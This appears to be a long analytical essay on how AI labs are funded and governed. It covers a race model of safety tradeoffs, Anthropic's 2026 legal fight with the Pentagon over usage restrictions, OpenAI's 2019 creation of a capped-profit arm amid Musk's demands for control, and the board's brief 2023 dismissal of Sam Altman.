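The runner-up limits how cautious the leader can be, because it can win by taking fewer precautions. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3, and it would prefer that risky victory to losing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. With the same lead, the chance is 60% at an enmity of 0.5 and zero at 0.2 or less.

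Having more teams or more information usually makes a disaster more likely. When skill ranges from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, two teams that don't know anyone's skill, even their own, each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the average chance of disaster is 50%. If they can see each other's skill, the average chance rises to about 67%.

By this reasoning, a government that fears a rival country will win would want its labs to skip precautions that slow them down. But the model doesn't include ownership, so two state laboratories would race in the same way as two companies. It also assumes a single, final winner. In practice, the lead has changed repeatedly, and followers are often only months behind. A lab that can lose the lead and regain it has less reason to take risks to be first, unless it expects some future system to end the competition.

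### The emails of July 2017

OpenAI's founders were already discussing rival states while the lab was a nonprofit. On 21 July 2017, Musk forwarded Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote in an email that OpenAI later published, suggesting that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed the same day and listed three stages for OpenAI: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for AI research and hardware from 2018, and then a "Government project", with question marks for the date.

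Musk called China "another reason" because the founders already had others. On 12 July, Sutskever had written that OpenAI needed 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible, and that AGI might require hardware costing up to $10 billion. The next day, Brockman reported that he, Musk and Sutskever thought the nonprofit form might no longer be right. The emails therefore show that fear of China reinforced a change the founders were already considering, mainly to raise money.

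Musk was also worried about theft, which is a reason for secrecy and good security but not for choosing a company over a charity, since a company can lose its secrets as easily. Brockman's list continued past the private company, and he expected the government to take a leading part at some point, though he did not know when.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, punished Anthropic, a leading lab, after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it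 won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users had always prohibited both uses.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic also argued that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

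Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

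Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

The Pentagon then moved its work to other suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon said it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows away from Claude and would no longer depend on one provider. By September it was about to move the last of its classified work, according to Vincent's (2026) *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

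Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings threatened Anthropic more than the loss of the contract did. Amazon and Google, which supply much of its compute, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, the ban would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A nonprofit lab that rented chips from the same companies would have been just as exposed. But government lawyers said in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

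### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | US District Court, Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
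| First ruling, 2026 | 26 March: designation blocked for the time being | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Main ruling, 2026 | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She saw no sign that officials really feared sabotage. Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once it is running on military systems. The Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation, and on 4 March an under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

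The majority in the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's account. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude so that it would not perform some national-security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

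In April, the Washington court had also put security ahead of Anthropic's interests. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed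 three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The courts disagree about what a lab risks by refusing a Pentagon demand. If Judge Lin is right, the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for airing the dispute in public, and a lab that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit treated the refusal itself as the impetus for the supply-chain risk designation (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Anthropic argues that companies now risk punishment whenever they reject a Pentagon demand, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports.

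The Pentagon also has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the system will do. That concern would justify choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin also said the Pentagon was free to do, but it is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's ban on unrelated business.

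Investors owned the lab that refused, and a nonprofit controls the lab that announced a deal within hours, so the dispute does not fit a simple contrast between compliant companies and principled nonprofits.

### Export controls, chips and distillation

On 12 June 2026, days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's tools. The German broadcaster DW reported that the administration cited the risk of "jailbreaking", in which users get around a model's safety rules with clever prompts. Anthropic briefly withdrew both models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*.

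These controls threatened the commercial labs' business model. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their most advanced models. A lab funded by American donations would have lost less income. But a nonprofit seeking to release its weights might have faced even more resistance, since a government that worries about jailbreaks has more reason to worry about a model that anyone can download and retrain.

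Other security measures affect Chinese labs. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese labs had used data centres in other countries to access Nvidia chips without importing them. According to unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

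In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). It is uncertain how much a crackdown would slow them. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official said distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

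Restrictions on chips and distillation can reduce the number of frontier labs and make a larger share of them American, but they do not favour companies over nonprofits. A Chinese university would have the same trouble getting chips as the Chinese company Moonshot, and an American charity could buy them if it had the money.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic stayed at the frontier throughout the dispute. It raised new capital in May, then went public and released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The $200 million Pentagon agreement was small beside Anthropic's commercial revenue, which reached that amount about every 26 hours at its third-quarter rate.

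The wider measures could have cost much more. Anthropic told the California court that it feared losing 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and multiple billions of dollars over the whole of 2026. Each billion would equal about 3% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year. More than a hundred business customers had told the company they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate, and the measures' full effect remains unknown because the court blocked them after less than a month. Anthropic's success shows that a lab can do without the Pentagon's business, but it is much less clear whether it could do without every company that works for the Pentagon.

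Commercial revenue made it easier to refuse the government. A nonprofit that depended on federal grants would have found it harder to say no, though one with private donors might have managed. In that respect, government pressure could favour commercial labs because private customers give them some independence from the state, which is the opposite of the usual reason.

A strong model also gave Anthropic some protection. In April 2026, while the dispute was in court, the company discussed its new Mythos model with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in the California order, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the model. These agencies wanted the best available model, even from a company the Pentagon had called a security risk.

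### Why the government buys instead of building

Governments in past security races often built their own laboratories, as the United States did to develop the atomic bomb. If security interests had determined who owned frontier AI, one might have expected a similar project, or the one Brockman had in mind in 2017. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that officials considered compulsion, but using the Act would still have left Anthropic in private hands.

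Cost offers a simpler explanation. The whole $200 million agreement would have covered about two days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Investors and other customers pay for the rest, so the Pentagon can use a frontier model for a small fraction of what it would cost to develop one. On this explanation, security interests add to the rewards of labs that already lead, but most of those rewards come from private money. If private funding ran out, or if officials decided that the strongest models were too dangerous to leave to companies, the same interests could favour a state laboratory.

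## Did OpenAI have to create a for-profit arm in 2019?

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which would employ most of its staff and raise money from investors while the original nonprofit stayed in control. The founders had been discussing such a change since the summer of 2017. They later fought over it in court, and the lawsuit made public many of their emails and private notes, which suggest that they sincerely doubted donors would ever pay for AGI. But in late 2017 Brockman and Sutskever also preferred a for-profit company to a well-funded nonprofit.

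### The $1 billion pledge

Altman was considering how to combine a nonprofit with start-up pay before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he asked Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI", in an email reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", but the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". OpenAI, which they announced that December, was a nonprofit without shares.

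Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk suggested announcing $1 billion instead "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. The nonprofit raised only about $135 million in all, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others.

Musk has given different figures for his share. In 2023 he wrote on X that he had donated $100 million, but in court he said $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The news summaries in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* include both $38 million and $45 million. Musk also paid the rent on an office building, which might explain part of the difference. Even $45 million is less than a twentieth of the sum he had offered to guarantee.

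### Why OpenAI wanted so much more compute

At first the founders expected talent to matter more than hardware. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large computing clusters played "a less important role". By June 2017 Sutskever thought 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly.

He had changed his mind because of a technical advance. A large cluster had once let Google run many experiments at the same time, but each experiment had to fit on a single machine, so a university could still compete. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors. Sutskever estimated that a lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. OpenAI was running into this limit with a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against copies of itself. Each experiment on the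 simplest version of the game, one against one, already used more than a thousand processor cores.

In his memo to Musk and Brockman of 12 July 2017, Sutskever explained why OpenAI needed 5,000 graphics processors. He had noticed that breakthroughs usually came from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they are testing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The speed of a lab's hardware therefore limits what the lab can discover. He also wanted OpenAI to have the best results in the field every year, to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, and to get exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras.

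According to the memo, growing from 600 processors to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them over the next year. Donors could manage that, but the memo also estimated that the hardware for AGI itself might cost $10 billion, ten times the original pledge and about 74 times what donors ever gave.

Some of Sutskever's forecasts were wrong. For example, he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. His upper limit for the cost of the hardware was much too low by today's standards, since Anthropic now spends almost that much every quarter. But the founders had to decide based on what they believed in 2017, which was that they would eventually need billions of dollars.

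### Musk's terms

On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's system beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, and the founders spent the following six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. At Musk's direction, his wealth manager had registered a public benefit corporation for this purpose by mid-September.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own 50–60% of the company. He would appoint four directors, and the ordinary shareholders would elect three. In practice, those three seats would go to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, and on a board of 16 his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

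But the rules Musk proposed would have let him delay that change. A new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked an appointment. If Musk had filled his four seats with allies, nobody could have ended their four-to-three majority without his consent.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep this control even if he did not currently intend to. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about the chief executive title. Musk replied within ten minutes that they should either leave or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure".

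Musk gave a different account at the trial, testifying that his majority would have shrunk quickly as other investors joined, and that his co-founders had gone back on an agreement because they wanted as many shares as possible. Brockman and Sutskever's letter gives his account some support, since they admitted that the prospect of financial returns had influenced them. But they also offered in it to give up their equity and make themselves easy to dismiss if Musk would work with them on other terms.

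The talks therefore broke down over control, after everyone had accepted a for-profit company. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, according to Altman's testimony, reported in The Mendocino Voice (2026). At that rate, his giving equaled about two-thirds of what OpenAI spent in 2017. When Musk stopped paying, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations.

### Five proposals in eighteen months

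The founders considered several other ways to pay for the lab before settling on OpenAI LP. The details below come from OpenAI's collection of emails and its *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which reprints parts of Brockman's private notes.

| Proposal | When | Money on offer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit company under Musk | September 2017 | Outside investment | Brockman and Sutskever objected to Musk's control |
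| Nonprofit with two more board seats for Musk | October 2017 | Musk might resume donating | Brockman and Sutskever never agreed |
| Merger into Tesla | Late 2017 to early 2018 | $1 billion budget, growing fast | OpenAI's team did not want to work at Tesla |
| Public sale of digital coins | January 2018 | $10 billion | Musk first backed it, then refused |
| For-profit arm without Musk | From early 2018 | Billions of dollars | Became OpenAI LP |

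The nonprofit proposal would also have required Brockman and Sutskever to promise not to leave for some time, and not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they did leave. They feared being stuck in an organisation that could not raise enough money while Musk started a competitor.

In an initial coin offering, an organisation creates digital tokens and sells them to the public, usually with a promise that they will be useful or valuable later. The method was fashionable in 2017. The offering OpenAI considered would have needed a for-profit subsidiary, so it would not really have kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit. Musk supported the idea in mid-January 2018, but by the end of the month he thought it would cause "a massive loss of credibility". OpenAI's leaders had also lost interest by then.

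Musk left the board in February 2018 and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, the only company he thought could get enough money. That December he wrote to his former colleagues that OpenAI had a 0% chance of staying relevant compared with Google without a dramatic change. He said that "even raising several hundred million won't be enough" and that the work needed "billions per year immediately."

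### OpenAI LP and its cap

OpenAI (2019) said it created the new company because it expected to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and because it wanted to offer employees equity, as a start-up would. It argued that no existing legal structure let it raise that capital and still serve its mission.

OpenAI's solution was a capped-profit company, which limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds, when investing would be less risky.

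The cap would significantly reduce the first investors' returns only if OpenAI became one of the most successful companies in history. Reaching the hundredfold limit in ten years would require a return of about 58% a year. The other terms were more demanding. Investors and employees had to agree that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI also said that for the time being it would work only on new technology, not commercial products, and that it hoped to wait until it had built safe AGI before deciding how to make a return.

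The first investors included Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more than seven times the total donations OpenAI ever received.

### A trial that left the question open

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charity he had helped to found, and Microsoft of helping them. Reports of the amount he sought range from $134 billion to $150 billion. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case without a trial. She said there was "plenty of evidence" for a jury to consider on Musk's claim that OpenAI had duped him into donating.

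The trial began in Oakland in late April and covered three of Musk's many claims. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. They did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it at once (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

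Musk had three years to sue, and he filed in August 2024. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI argued that any harm had occurred before 2021, which would make his suit too late. The company had sent him its announcement of OpenAI LP before publishing it in 2019. OpenAI says he asked only for a clear statement that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lawyers were still preparing it on 26 May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be difficult to win, because when Musk should have known about the alleged wrong is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. No reliable report of a ruling had appeared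 by early December 2026.

A decision on the merits would not have settled whether OpenAI needed investors either. The court would have had to decide whether the founders' dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman had breached it. Neither question depends on whether OpenAI could have raised the money another way.

The lawsuit made much better evidence public, though each side chose which parts to show. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's note of 6 November 2017 that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation, but left out Sutskever's remark in the same notes that he "can be made happy in the non-profit world". They also wrote that Musk had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic, but in the full notes of the call, Musk was asking how to move from a nonprofit to a company that was "essentially philanthropic".

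OpenAI was also selective. The large collection of emails it published in December 2024 contains none of Brockman's notes, some of which are awkward for the company. It published longer extracts from the notes only after Musk's lawyers had quoted them, and those extracts still have gaps. They include Brockman's admission that "the true answer is that we want him out" and his remark that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says he meant accepting Musk's conditions and then converting anyway, which he and Sutskever never did. That reading is plausible, because in the same notes Brockman worried about saying he was committed to the nonprofit when he might drop that commitment within three months.

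The emails and notes are still more reliable than the testimony. Altman and Musk both had a lot to gain from the verdict, and both had trouble under questioning. Musk had to give up his earlier figure of $100 million, and his lawyer confronted Altman with testimony from four former colleagues that he had lied to or misled people.

### Evidence that only investors could pay

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk about his and Sutskever's conversations with possible backers. He wrote that they could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments". This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, because Brockman was comparing how the same people responded to two different requests. He also had little reason to understate the appetite for donations, since he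 argued in the same email that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

OpenAI also struggled to raise donations. Altman testified that he and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors after Musk stopped paying, when they thought they needed hundreds of millions and eventually billions. Musk had also found donors hard to persuade. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained in November 2017 that several people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing and that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash. He predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion.

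Musk had a motive for discouraging his colleagues, because he wanted OpenAI to join Tesla. He also proved far too pessimistic about what a for-profit OpenAI could raise, so he might have been too pessimistic about donors as well. But even when the point no longer suited him, his lawyers wrote in their filing that the founders had become concerned in 2017 that AGI would need more money than a nonprofit could raise from donations. The two sides of the lawsuit disagreed about what the founders had promised but agreed that the founders had this worry.

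In testimony on 12 May 2026, Altman argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman replied, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit."

Neither comparison fits OpenAI's position in 2019 very well. Stanford has had more than a century to accumulate rich graduates, while OpenAI was three years old. The $200 billion is the current value of the Foundation's stake in the company, far more than anyone thought OpenAI needed in 2019. A nonprofit OpenAI would have needed donors to give a few hundred million dollars a year in the early 2020s. It had no sign that they would, and Microsoft was willing to invest that much almost immediately.

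### Evidence that OpenAI had a choice

In November 2017, Brockman was much less worried about money than OpenAI's later accounts suggest. He gave $150 million as an "upper bound" on the lab's needs for 2018 and noted that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI's tax return implies that it spent only about $50 million that year, roughly what Altman and Brockman had raised from donors.

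Other donors also gave more after the quarrel with Musk. If he had provided 70% of the cash by November 2017, as he claimed, and never gave more than $45 million in total, everyone else had given at most about $19 million by then. They eventually gave more than $90 million, so at least $70 million must have come later. Musk was complaining when he made the 70% claim and may have exaggerated, but this still suggests that OpenAI depended on him less than it had seemed to.

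Brockman's ranking of the options is harder to explain by a lack of money alone. He put a for-profit company with suitable controls first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and leaving to start something else third. OpenAI says he and Sutskever were open to a nonprofit if it could raise enough. But his second choice already assumed a well-funded nonprofit, and he still preferred the company. He may have meant less than the full $10 billion by "lots of funding", in which case cost could explain part of his preference.

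Some of the other reasons were personal. At the meeting on 6 November 2017, Altman told Brockman and Sutskever that he cared most about keeping them motivated, and that if a nonprofit would not make them happy, "let's figure out the b-corp". Sutskever had only a weak preference and might well have stayed at a nonprofit. They decided to try raising money as a nonprofit for a while, but by the end of January 2018 Altman was working on a different structure.

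They could also have kept Musk as a donor. In October 2017 he offered a way to continue as a nonprofit, and there was some chance he would donate again if they accepted. Refusing was defensible, since two more board seats would have given more power to a man they feared wanted absolute control. But the refusal was a decision about governance, and it made the shortage of money worse. A different agreement in September might also have kept him, though he would probably have had to accept less power than he wanted.

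Elon Musk's money alone would not have kept OpenAI at the frontier for long. He had been giving $20 million a year. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between him and OpenAI, doubted that he would risk his personal fortune on OpenAI, since he wanted to use that money to pay for a settlement on Mars.

OpenAI may have needed investors urgently, even though Altman told Musk in December 2018 that it had enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". The nonprofit had spent about $80 million over 2017 and 2018, and donors gave it only about $135 million in its whole history, so what remained would have lasted about a year at the 2018 rate, and less if the lab grew. Altman was probably counting money from investors, whom OpenAI publicly named three months later, or savings from the computing deal he was negotiating with Microsoft.

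If Cottier and colleagues' cost estimates are right, a nonprofit that raised $50 million a year could probably have developed GPT-3 without investors, but GPT-4 would have taken all of its income for three or four years. So donors could have kept OpenAI near the frontier until about 2020, but probably not until 2023. The founders did not have to create a for-profit arm in March 2019, but they had good reason not to wait until the money was nearly gone, when investors could have demanded more control.

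All of this assumes that OpenAI had to stay at the frontier. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. It also committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, like-minded project that came close to building AGI first. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it would merge with such an organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing. A nonprofit with $50 million a year could have done a great deal of safety research without staying at the frontier.

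But the charter also required OpenAI to be at the cutting edge, on the reasoning that policy and safety work alone would have too little influence. Nine months earlier, Sutskever had listed getting the best results each year as the first requirement in his memo. Pursuing that goal took far more money than any donor had offered. The founders adopted it because of their beliefs about AGI, when their bills were still small enough for donors to pay.

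## How much control did OpenAI's nonprofit keep after 2019, and why?

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept full legal control of it. The board could dismiss the chief executive, hold back a product or merge with a more careful rival. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman but had to let him return within days. OpenAI's leaders later planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped that part of the plan in 2025 after talks with two state attorneys general. The nonprofit still appoints the company's whole board, but it gave up its claim to all profits above a fixed limit, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

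### The board's powers and Microsoft's money

The for-profit arm's operating agreement gave the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", according to *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025). Altman told Congress in May 2023 that directors had a legal duty to the mission, that most of them were independent and held no equity, and that the nonprofit would govern any AGI that OpenAI built.

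*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, explains how some of these rules worked. Directors with a financial stake had to be in the minority and could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. OpenAI's contract gave Microsoft no right to AGI. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it held its charitable assets, could take action against directors who neglected the mission.

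Microsoft's investments in OpenAI gave it no seat on the board. In 2016 it had offered OpenAI cheap cloud computing, partly for the publicity, but by 2018 OpenAI's bills were too large to justify as marketing. Microsoft then invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was 'amateur city'*. In return it got a capped share of OpenAI's profits and the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. These rights included an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020, according to GeekWire. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the company's board to expect $92 billion back on the $13 billion, about seven times the investment, with the figure growing by 20% a year from 2025.

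Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, still worried about relying on a company he did not control. In 2022 he wrote to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become another IBM. In the 1980s IBM had hired the young Microsoft to supply an operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft later overtook it. Nadella testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, so its own AI teams had to give up computing power to OpenAI.

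By late 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft depended on each other. But Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's models, while OpenAI had no quick way to replace Microsoft's chips.

### The dismissal of Altman

Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the board acted. At the other directors' request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, Reuters reports. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, also gave the board evidence. She testified that her concern was "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times (2026)). Helen Toner, a director, testified that the board had no single reason for removing Altman, but that the pattern included his "resistance of board oversight" (Fortune (2026)).

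The board had six members. Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo voted for the dismissal, without telling Altman or Brockman, the other two. Events then moved quickly:

- On Friday 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his post as chairman and resigned from the company the same day.
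- Within 24 hours Microsoft completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them. Nadella testified that hiring them might have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar.
- Over the weekend the remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. They also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch.
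- On Monday 20 November, after Nadella had publicly offered Altman and Brockman jobs, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft. They wanted Altman back and the directors gone.
- Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter within a day or so, and *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* gives a figure above 750. Murati and Sutskever both signed, although their evidence had led to Altman's dismissal. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to TechYes (2026). The staff also had a pending share sale to protect, which went ahead early in 2024.

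Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman. Altman had to accept an internal investigation (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*) and did not immediately regain his board seat. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board.

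One of Musk's lawyers said Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing the new directors. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. Text messages from that week show that Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed possible directors. GeekWire found that Microsoft's chief technology officer gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined in March 2024.

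Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. That was formally true, but directors who had just seen OpenAI nearly collapse had good reason to choose people its main supplier would accept. Microsoft later had a non-voting observer at board meetings, but gave up that role in July 2024 (Meyer (2024), in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*).

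### Could the board have won?

Some people conclude from these events that legal control is weak, because an organisation's funders and staff can leave. Microsoft needed people, models and computers to replace OpenAI. It owned the computers, had rights to the models, and was planning for hiring costs nearly twice its total investment in OpenAI. Nadella had said in an interview that "we are below them, above them and around them". He explained in court that he had meant the technology, and that Microsoft would have kept its position in AI if OpenAI had collapsed, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. The directors could have been left controlling an organisation with few staff and no one to run its models.

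But carrying out the threat would have hurt Microsoft too. Nadella feared that Altman and Brockman might start a new company or join Google or Musk's xAI. Moving 700 people would also have disrupted ChatGPT and the Microsoft products that used OpenAI's models. Microsoft therefore had a strong interest in keeping OpenAI intact. The old directors had enough bargaining power to secure an investigation, keep D'Angelo on the board and keep Altman off it for a few months.

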